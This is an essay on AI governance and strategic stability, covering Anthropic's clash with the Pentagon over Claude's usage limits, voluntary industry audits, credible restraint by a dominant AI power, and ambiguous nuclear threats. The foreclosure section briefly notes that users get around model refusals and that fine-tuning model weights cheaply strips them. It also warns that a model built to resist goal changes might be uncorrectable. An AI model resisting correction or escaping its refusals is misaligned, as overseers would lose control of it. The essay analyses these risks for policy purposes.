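Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the Pentagon. The loosened terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and assist offensive cyber operations, but not to carry out "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while these limits were in place and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

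That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

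The Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits on its operations and that no company should have a veto. A spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception. Few commanders would want to make such a call during a battle. Thayer (2026) argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the armed forces face operational uncertainty if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

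The government was therefore refusing to rule out by contract something its own spokesman said it did not want to do. It may have objected only to taking instructions from a supplier, or wanted to keep the option open. "All lawful uses" would include some autonomous weapons, because Pentagon policy allows them after review. A foreign government has no reliable way to tell which motive mattered more.

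On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that this was the first such designation of an American company.

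Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The government had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but it conceded that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin also confirmed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier.

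On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority also found no breach of the Constitution. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

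Together, the rulings stop the government from enforcing its wider boycott but let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run. The effect may be broader in practice, since Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers are advising contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### What a supplier can enforce

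Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits, the company would have struggled to find out whether the Pentagon was keeping to them. Judge Lin found that the limits were "purely contractual". Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. It would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak.

A supplier has some power over a customer's future use because it can withhold its next model. Anthropic has to train a replacement for a deployed Claude model because it cannot update the model like ordinary software. A customer that loses access to new models is left with one that soon becomes outdated.

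The government valued Anthropic's models. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and his ban allowed six months to phase it out. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

But this power depends on what competitors do. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. The deal included safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

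Suppose four companies make models good enough for the government to use, and each has an independent 70% chance of insisting on a certain limit. The chance that all four insist is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the government has about a 76% chance of finding a supplier that will drop the limit.

Anthropic's refusal was still a costly signal. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, so its customers and staff have good reason to think it meant what it said. A Chinese planner learns much less from it, because he needs to know what the Pentagon will do.

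### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

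This pledge is stronger than a usage policy. Anyone can see whether a company has met a deadline, and an outside auditor will examine records that the public never sees. Six companies accepted the same duties, so none has to bear the expense alone. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due.

An auditor could establish whether a company has a safety team, how large it is, and whether managers have released models over the team's objections. The auditor could also check that the company ran the tests it claimed to have run, and compare its public accident reports with its internal logs. This could be done by examining a sample of records instead of reading everything. If a company had mishandled 1% of its safety reviews, an auditor who examined 300 reviews at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least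 one that was mishandled.

That only works for reviews the company recorded and handed over. An auditor would struggle to find a project that managers had deliberately hidden, and no audit can prove that a model is safe. An auditor at Anthropic would also see no more of the Pentagon's use of Claude than Anthropic does, so the audits will provide little evidence about whether people control American weapons.

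Auditors may also lack independence if the companies they audit choose and pay them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000 and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Enron collapsed the following year. Publishing audit reports would help, as would requiring companies to explain publicly why they dismissed an auditor.

### What makes a reversal costly

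Google's staff forced the company to make its pledge in 2018 but could not stop it from breaking the pledge in 2025. AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so they can take a threat to resign seriously, but only if many people make it together. In April 2024, Google dismissed dozens of employees after protests against a cloud-computing contract with Israel. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though only in a personal capacity.

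Customers can push a company to keep a pledge or to drop it. After the government's announcements, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear, confusion or doubt about dealing with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. A company that sells mainly to the public might lose more by agreeing to military work than by refusing it, but few large AI companies can ignore the government and its contractors.

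A contract is harder to change than a web page because the other party has to agree. But it protects only the parties who sign it. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits and then broken them, neither China nor an American the Pentagon had spied on could have sued under the contract.

The law does little to stop a company from dropping a pledge. American regulators can act against a company that deceives its customers, but one that openly changes its policy for the future has usually deceived nobody. The law gives some protection to a company that keeps its pledge, though the two courts disagreed about how much. Anthropic has argued that the Washington ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. An act of Congress forbidding the uses themselves would be much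 stronger than any of these pressures, because it would bind the Pentagon no matter which company it bought from.

Competition usually makes it easier for a company to drop a pledge. A company that keeps a limit alone loses business without preventing the use it objects to, so its managers can reasonably question what the limit achieves. Dropping the limit would be harder if all the leading companies had accepted it together, since the first to do so would stand out. The Accord sets a common rule of this kind for audits, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed something similar for capability limits, but the companies have no common rule on autonomous weapons.

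### Pledges in a changing world

The companies reply that a commitment has to change as technology and threats do. Google reserved this right in its 2018 principles, where it wrote of a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Its old list of banned uses suited separate tools built for separate purposes, but it is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model that can both write poetry and plan an air raid. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also persuaded many people in the industry that democracies need better weapons. A company that strictly kept a promise never to work on weapons could not help shoot down the drones attacking Ukrainian cities.

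Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is partly conditional too. Amodei objected to uses that are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", which suggests the company might allow them once its models improve. Its objection to mass surveillance is more durable, because better models would make surveillance more effective.

These are good reasons for revising a pledge, but they do not justify revising it overnight. A company can blame almost any reversal on new circumstances, like the president whom survey respondents largely forgave for breaking a promise. A company could make its pledge more useful by stating beforehand what evidence would lead it to revise the pledge, and by promising to give notice. A state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice and explain its reasons. If Google had promised six months' notice, its staff,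 customers and foreign governments would have had until August 2025 to object or prepare.

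## Could the leading AI power promise not to exploit its lead?

A company that drops a pledge still has to answer to its staff, its customers and the courts, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not have to answer to anyone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States, which could develop very powerful AI well before other countries, might convince its rivals beforehand that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them.

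Patell and Guest call destroying a rival's independence in this way "trampling", and a policy of not doing it "restraint". If the United States promised restraint, it could still outgrow and out-invent its rivals, and would give up only the option of threatening their survival. In return, it would be less likely to suffer a preventive attack by a state that expected to be trampled. Patell and Guest therefore deny that restraint is a favour to adversaries. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

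### An advantage that may be out of reach

James Fearon, the theorist of costly signals, doubts that AI could give any state this much power over a nuclear-armed rival. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that the leader would need either to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or to have a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. A defence would have to stop more than missiles, because a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities as traffickers smuggle drugs.

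Destroying 95% of China's roughly 620 warheads would not be enough to disarm it, because about 31 would survive. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, most leaders would not take that risk without complete certainty, which AI cannot provide. Pimpale (2026) argues instead, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another. Fearon's argument is weakest if the lead opens up within months, because the rival would have little time to add decoys and hide more weapons.

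Even if Fearon is right, a rival's leaders will act on what they believe. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would act forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months.

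Chinese leaders do not seem to be this worried yet. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition, not a sudden defeat. But American policy could change their minds. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence, the decisive military advantage it would bring, also gives rivals a reason to go to war over it.

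### Why this promise is harder than most

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. One is the power shift problem, in which penalties that seem large today would be small compared with what a dominant state could gain. Forfeiting $1 trillion would take about 3% of America's annual output now, but 0.3% if AI made the economy ten times larger. A dominant state might also escape the penalty, because other countries would no longer be strong enough to impose it.

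In the type shift problem, the state's aims change. An election could bring in more aggressive leaders, or the same leaders could become more ambitious once conquest looked easy. No official has ever held so much power over other countries, so even a leader's long record of moderation is weak evidence of how they would use it.

### A model of the promise

An appendix to the paper contains a simple model of a binding promise by the leader. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage. It may be aggressive, or it may be restrained, meaning that it gains nothing from using its advantage against state B. A knows which it is, but B does not.

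First, A makes a promise and will lose *m* if it breaks it. B then decides whether to attack. If B attacks, each side loses *c* and the game ends. If B waits, A gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive A values exploitation at *V<sub>D</sub>*, and exploitation would make B lose *V<sub>B</sub>*, which is more than *c*.

With *c* = 20, *V<sub>D</sub>* = 100 and *V<sub>B</sub>* = 80, the outcomes are:

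| What happens | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| B waits and A exploits its advantage | −*m* | 100 − *m* | −80 |
| B waits and A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty for breaking the promise is 40, an aggressive A still gains 60 by breaking it. If the penalty is 110, an aggressive A would lose 10, so it holds back, and B can safely wait. In general, both types of leader hold back only if the penalty is at least as large as the prize (*V<sub>D</sub>* ≤ *m*).

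B learns nothing about A's character from the promise, because an aggressive A would also make it to avoid being attacked. The promise works only through the penalty for breaking it, which makes the power shift problem severe. If there were only a 20% chance that anyone could enforce the penalty against a dominant A, a penalty of 110 would amount to an expected penalty of just 22, and A would need to stake at least 500 for the promise to work.

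Spending money up front does even less to make the promise credible. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid B's attack, while an aggressive A would pay up to 120 because it would also gain the chance to exploit its lead. An aggressive state would therefore spend any sum that a restrained one would. Scrapping bombers can reveal a state's intentions because an aggressive state needs them more, but here the aggressive state gains more from seeming peaceful.

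For the type shift problem, Patell and Guest assume that B believes A is restrained today but has a probability *p* of turning aggressive by the time it is dominant. B then waits only if *p* ≤ *c*/*V<sub>B</sub>*, which is 25% with these numbers. If A had a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year, the risk would reach about 23% after five years and 26% after six, so B would accept a promise that had to last five years but not six. The 25% limit matters only if the penalty is too small to restrain the new leaders. A reliable penalty of 110 would also bind successors who valued conquest at 100, but not those who valued it at 200.

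### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, since none would be enough alone. The table gives rough ratings of each.

| Measure | Cost to the United States | Visibility to a rival | How easily a later government could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public commitments and talks | Low | High | Very easily |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | Low | High for the text, low for the model's behaviour | Easily |
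| Appointments and usage rules | Low | Partial | Easily |
| Legal limits on first strikes | Moderate | High | With difficulty, though a president might evade them |
| Assets in escrow | High | High | With difficulty, unless it could seize them back |
| Active shields | Very high | Low without intrusive inspection | By altering the weapons or building others |
| Automatic degradation | Very high | Low without intrusive inspection | By building systems outside the scheme |

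Public commitments are easy to make, and regular talks would help American officials learn whether rivals believed those commitments. But rivals will also compare them with what American officials do. In October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that Washington was also strengthening a ban on Chinese companies around the time of the Shenzhen understanding.

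A model specification sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into theirs, so that their models would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. A rival could read the specification but could not easily tell whether the model followed it. Anyone who has the model's files can also cheaply train it to stop refusing.

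The president could appoint people with a record of respecting sovereignty, particularly to oversee special access programmes, the highly secret Pentagon projects that might contain AI-designed weapons. The government could also stop limiting reports on some of these programmes to a handful of people in Congress. It could state that it would use AI-designed weapons only in response to aggression.

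Legal limits are the most promising of the near-term measures, because a rival could see them and a president could not repeal them alone. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, nuclear or not. It would have to word the law carefully, because an AI-run attack might involve no troops and be over in an hour. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week. Congress would also have to narrow the rules on covert action, which sometimes let a president inform only eight of its leaders. Presidents also interpret such laws in their own favor, as when the Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

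The remaining proposals are speculative. In an escrow scheme, a third party would hold American assets and keep or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, which the United States could house in another country and use remotely. If the host destroyed the chips at the first sign of aggression, the United States would have to overpower the host and the rival at the same time. The assets would have to keep their value as AI made America richer, so Patell and Guest suggest adding to them over time or even depositing prized historical artefacts, which AI could not make more plentiful.

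Automatic degradation would impose the penalty without a third party. For example, a switch could cut power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. But a rival might forge evidence of a strike to disable the data centres. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this process in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, so an automatic penalty may still depend on other governments to enforce it.

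### Removing the option

Foreclosure guarantees would remove the option of trampling rather than make it less attractive. They could therefore solve both the power shift and type shift problems, because neither a larger prize nor a more aggressive president would restore the option.

The United States could guarantee that its AI systems lacked certain abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons, or that they would refuse to use those abilities no matter who gave the order. Special chips might help enforce such limits, but they could take several years to develop. The engineer Eric Drexler's idea of active shields would apply the same principle to weapons, because the shields could fire only after an enemy attacked. A simpler version would be a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace.

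These guarantees face serious technical difficulties:

- **Control.** Developers cannot yet make a model refuse reliably, and users often find ways around its limits.
- **Proof.** A rival would have to confirm that the known models were safe and that there were no secret ones.
- **Inventions.** A model that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries in physics or biology that engineers could turn into weapons.
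- **Successors.** A safe model might help build a later one without the same limits.

Developers could try to build a model that would help create only successors with the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this would be difficult and dangerous. People might be unable to correct a model designed to resist changes to its goals, and a government could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

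Active shields would have to make up much of the American arsenal, or a rival would worry about the remaining weapons. They would also have to recognise an attack correctly, even though the United States might fake one to unlock its weapons and a rival might disguise a real one to keep them locked. A partial guarantee could still help, since a rival would have less to fear from an American first strike that would probably fail.

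### Does uncertainty help?

In the model, B knows that A will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest argue that a real rival would be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether the United States would use it at others' expense. The United States might therefore need to provide much less reassurance.

Suppose B thinks there is an 80% chance that a dominant A would exploit its advantage. If B is certain that A will become dominant, it attacks, because 80% is above the 25% limit. But if B thinks there is only a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that A would get it if it is, the overall risk of exploitation is 20%, and B waits. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that the leader would also be unsure how large its lead was and how long it would last, so it would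 have less reason to gamble on it.

However, the limit depends on how much the rival thinks it could lose. A government that feared destruction might put its loss at 400 instead of 80, and would then accept at most a 5% risk. Its estimates could also change suddenly. In 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test, and some American officials still did not believe the evidence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts no equivalent test for an AI breakthrough, so a false rumour would be hard to disprove. Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before very powerful AI arrives would be more dangerous than its arrival.

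Some reassurances could increase the fear they were meant to reduce. If the United States announced strict new rules for AI-designed weapons, B might conclude that such weapons were close. Suppose B lowered its estimate that A would exploit an advantage from 80% to 70%, but raised its estimate that A would get one from 50% to 80%. The overall risk would rise from 20% to 28%, and B would attack. Patell and Guest recognise this danger but think the benefits probably outweigh it, because new rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive weapon.

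Uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for restraint when a rival is moderately worried and has time to revise its views gradually, but much less so in a crisis.

### Can any state trust a rival with superintelligence?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think such a promise would not be credible. They argue that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely instead on threats to sabotage dangerous projects. Delaney also finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant.

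The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 gives some support to both sides. The United States did not use its bombs to conquer the Soviet Union, though it had few of them. Stalin did not rely on American restraint, and he built his own bomb as fast as he could.

Hendrycks and Khoja are persuasive about purely verbal assurances, and the model supports them. But a rival does not need complete trust to decide against a war that might destroy it. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Reassurance can therefore change what they do, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should cooperate to control the development of superintelligence, which could make this promise unnecessary.

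### Mutual restraint and resilience

Mazarr's alternative relies less on the leader's good intentions. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. The more likely dangers are separate incidents, such as an engineered disease, a cyberattack on infrastructure or an AI system that escapes control.

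He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" with four parts. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. Each would gather better intelligence on the other's progress and on emerging dangers, and would invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, each would make its society and its AI industry harder to cripple, for example by dispersing data centres, strengthening cyber defences and preparing to keep essential services running. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, whatever course AI development takes.

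A weaker state can make itself more resilient without trusting anyone, which is a major advantage over a promise from the leader. But Karl Mueller, a contributor to the RAND collection, observes that a state cannot both protect itself as fully as possible and reassure rivals by remaining vulnerable. Dispersed and hidden data centres would also be harder for inspectors to find. If AI progress were sudden, the weaker state might not have time to prepare.

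The two approaches work better together, because a resilient rival makes conquest less attractive. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state win, from an overwhelming one, which would let it win with almost no losses. If B could still inflict losses of 60 on A, the prize in the model would fall from 100 to 40, and a penalty of 40 would be enough to deter A.

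Nuclear retaliation is the most obvious way to inflict such losses. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. The United States could encourage that confidence by not building defences or first-strike weapons that threatened a rival's ability to retaliate. This would be a much larger sacrifice than adding a line to a model specification, because the United States would have to accept that Russia and China could still destroy American cities.

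## When does ambiguity make a rivalry safer?

A rival that doubts whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage has less reason to attack. That doubt comes from the technology, but governments also create doubt on purpose. Such ambiguity can make a rivalry safer when the possible punishment is severe and believable, or when it lets a weak state feel protected without building weapons. It is more dangerous when the punishment is mild, when a vague warning pushes a leader into acting on it, or when secrecy hides a race until it is hard to stop. The evidence on vague responses comes partly from real crises, but evidence on hidden thresholds and capabilities comes mostly from models.

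### The 1991 warning to Iraq

On 9 January 1991, as an American-led coalition prepared to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. He brought a letter from President George H. W. Bush to Saddam Hussein. Bush warned Saddam against the use of chemical or biological weapons, the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and terrorism against the coalition. Americans would "demand the strongest possible response", and Iraq would pay "a terrible price". The letter did not mention nuclear weapons. Baker told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the United States would aim to remove its government, and said "this is not a threat, it is a promise".

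Bush had already decided privately at Camp David in December that he would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical or biological ones. Sagan (2000) reconstructs this decision in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* from the memoirs of Bush and his advisers. Baker wrote in his memoir that he had "deliberately left the impression" that nuclear retaliation was possible.

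Iraq did not use its chemical weapons, and some Iraqi officials later credited the American threat. General Wafic al-Samarrai, a former head of military intelligence, said Saddam was convinced that the Americans would respond with nuclear weapons. Aziz and others told UN inspectors much the same in 1995. FAS's *Gulf War Non-Use of Chemical Weapons* also treats fear of retaliation as the most likely explanation.

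Sagan distrusts this testimony. Iraq could win sympathy abroad by presenting itself as the victim of nuclear threats. Saddam could also tell his commanders that he had spared the country a nuclear attack, which sounded better than admitting he feared for his own position.

Recordings and interrogations that became available after the 2003 invasion weaken the case further. *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) reports that Aziz refused to deliver Bush's letter, and that Saddam may never have read it. Days after the meeting, Saddam told his commanders to make chemical and biological weapons ready for attacks on Israeli and Saudi cities, but to use them only if "we are obliged". He was holding them back to stop the coalition from marching on Baghdad.

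Saddam also expected the worst whatever he did, so American threats gave him little reason to hold back. The historian David Palkki explains in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) that Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons simply because he had invaded Kuwait, and believed Washington had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s. Golov concluded from captured Iraqi records in *Deterrence in the Gulf War* (2013) that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role.

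Saddam went on to burn the oil fields and order terrorist attacks, and Bush ended the war without removing him. Iraqi leaders concluded that their own chemical and biological weapons had deterred the United States. There is little support in the records for citing 1991 as a success for vague nuclear threats, as opponents of an American no-first-use pledge often do.

### The commitment trap

Panda and Narang's first reason for calculated ambiguity was that it leaves a president free not to act. But Sagan argues that even a vague threat can create a commitment trap. The threat adds to deterrence only if the adversary thinks the president would feel bound to carry it out, and a president who feels bound may use nuclear weapons when he otherwise would not.

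Suppose there is a 20% chance of a chemical attack in a war, and a 5% chance that the president would answer one with nuclear weapons. The chance of nuclear use is then 1%. A vague nuclear threat might cut the chance of a chemical attack to 10%, but raise the chance of a nuclear reply from 5% to 40%, because the president would look weak if he did nothing. The chance of nuclear use would then rise to 4%.

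Sagan's main historical example is Cuba. In September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles there, without saying what he would do. When the missiles appeared in October, he told his advisers that he should have said "we don't care", but that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. The vague wording left him a choice of responses, but he did not think he could ignore the missiles.

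Governments also struggle to keep a threat vague when many officials speak for them. In 1998 General Eugene Habiger, who commanded American nuclear forces, told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction, although the official policy was only that they might be. Bush's memoirs created a further problem by revealing that his hints of nuclear retaliation had been a bluff. A later president who made similar hints might have to be more explicit to avoid seeming to bluff too.

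Hints of nuclear use can make a chemical attack more likely. Sagan cites evidence that Saddam feared a nuclear strike on Baghdad and authorised a special missile unit to fire chemical and biological weapons if one destroyed the city. On 28 January 1991, American bombs set off such a large explosion at an ammunition bunker near Basra that Soviet and Israeli officials asked Washington whether it was nuclear. Iraqi officers could have mistaken an explosion in Baghdad for a nuclear strike.

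Leaders can escape the commitment trap, as Bush did when he left Saddam in power after Iraq had ignored two of his three warnings. But nobody has tested whether a leader could escape it in the case that worries Sagan most, a large chemical or biological attack after the leader has hinted at nuclear retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Putin's Nuclear Threats and the Commitment Trap* applies Sagan's argument to Ukraine, warning that a president who answered Russian nuclear threats with his own might later feel forced to carry them out.

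### The red line in Syria

President Barack Obama was clearer about what he was forbidding in Syria. In August 2012 he said that his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his "calculus". He did not say how he would respond, and "a whole bunch" left room for small attacks. In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. It promised more help to the rebels but ordered no strike, and the attack on Ghouta took place two months later.

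On 31 August Obama announced that he had decided to bomb Syrian government targets but would first ask Congress, which seemed likely to refuse. Before it voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Obama agreed.

Critics say Obama failed to enforce his red line and taught America's rivals to doubt the next one. Some connect this to Russia's seizure of Crimea six months later, though there is little evidence that Putin's decision depended on it. Defenders reply that the threat of air strikes made Syria join the chemical weapons ban and hand over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which bombing could not have safely destroyed.

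These readings are about different effects of the red line. It failed to deter Assad, who crossed it, but it achieved a lot as a means of pressure afterwards, even though he kept some weapons and carried out more chemical attacks. Buch and Sagan predicted in December 2013 that Assad might keep a reserve as insurance, since Iraq and Libya had shown that the United States might help overthrow a government that had already disarmed.

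Neither Bush nor Obama imposed the punishment his words had suggested. Bush could deny having promised anything specific, whereas critics reproached Obama for years. But Obama's clarity helped after the Ghouta attack. Once investigators had confirmed the use of sarin, nobody could plausibly argue that the attack fell short of his red line, so governments could concentrate on how to respond.

### Hiding the threshold

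Suppose a rival is moving forces towards a border in steps. It can take up to 15 steps, and each is worth 1 to it. If it crosses the defender's line, the defender punishes it and it loses *L*. It has to decide in advance how far to go, and it learns only afterwards whether it crossed the line.

If the defender announces a line at 10, the rival can stop there and gain 10. Going on to 15 would leave it with 15 − *L*, which is −5 if *L* is 20 and 7 if *L* is 8. Either way it does better to stop at 10.

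Now suppose the line is hidden and equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15. The first five steps are safe. Each later step gains the rival 1 but raises the chance of punishment by 10 percentage points, which adds *L*/10 to its expected loss. If *L* is 20, each later step adds 2 to the expected loss, so the rival stops at 5. If *L* is 8, each adds only 0.8, so the rival goes to 15. It is then certain to be punished, but it still ends up with 7 instead of the 5 it would have gained by stopping at 5.

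| Cost of the punishment (*L*) | Where the rival stops if the line is announced at 10 | Where it stops if the line is hidden between 5 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 8 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 |

The rival will stop at the announced line if the punishment is greater than 5, which is what the rival could gain by continuing past it. The hidden line restrains the rival only if the punishment is greater than 10. Vagueness therefore deters more than an announced line when the punishment is severe, but fails when it is mild.

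A severe punishment may deter no more than a mild one if the rival doubts that it will come. A 40% chance of losing 20 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 8. Pakistan has some reason to keep its nuclear threshold vague, because India has to take a nuclear response seriously. A government that usually answers cyberattacks with modest sanctions would do better with a clear line.

The defender could also make the rival stop at 5 by announcing a line there, if *L* were 20 and the rival believed the announcement. But a defender that would fight only at 10 would be bluffing, and a sixth step would expose the bluff. Hiding the line can discourage the sixth to tenth steps without committing the defender to punish them.

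This works only if the rival knows roughly where the line might be. If the line was at 10 but the rival thought it lay between 12 and 20, the rival could take 12 steps in good faith and start a war. Sagan describes a similar way that a believable threat can fail, when an adversary plans an attack that it wrongly thinks is too small to provoke a nuclear response. According to *Iraq versus the United States*, Iraqi leaders prepared for a nuclear strike in case they had misjudged the American threshold.

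### Hiding whether a weapon exists

Arms inspections, which supporters usually assume promote peace through openness about weapons, could instead encourage a weak country to arm. Sandeep Baliga, one of the economists behind the attribution model, had earlier modeled this effect with Tomas Sjöström in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008). In their model, a strong country faces a weak one that may be building advanced weapons. The strong country's leader may be a dove, who does not want to attack; a hawk, who attacks regardless; or an opportunist, who attacks if the weak country is unarmed but can be deterred if it is armed. The weak country does not know which kind of leader it faces.

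Suppose 40% of possible leaders are doves, 50% are opportunists and 10% are hawks. The weak country would lose 100 if it were attacked, or 60 if it had advanced weapons to defend itself. A weapons programme costs 8 and has a 50% chance of success.

If inspectors always reveal the truth, an unarmed country has a 60% chance of being attacked and an expected loss of 60. Only hawks would attack an armed country, so its expected loss is 6. The programme cuts the average loss from 60 to 33, so it is well worth its cost.

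Without inspections, the strong country cannot see whether the programme succeeded, so success does not change the chance of an attack. The weapons help only if an attack comes. If the chance of an attack is 40%, the programme saves 8 on average (50% × 40% × 40), which equals its cost, so the weak country may or may not arm. This uncertainty deters some of the opportunists, an effect Baliga and Sjöström call "deterrence by doubt". It gives the weak country some protection even if that country builds no weapons.

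Hawks and doves in the strong country benefit from this ambiguity, because inspectors' findings would not change their plans and they would rather the weak country did not arm. Opportunists may prefer inspections, because without them they sometimes attack a country that turns out to be armed. Ambiguity is most useful when the weak country's programme is neither cheap nor very expensive. If it is cheap, the weak country will probably arm anyway, and ambiguity just hides the result. If it is very expensive, the country will not arm even under inspection.

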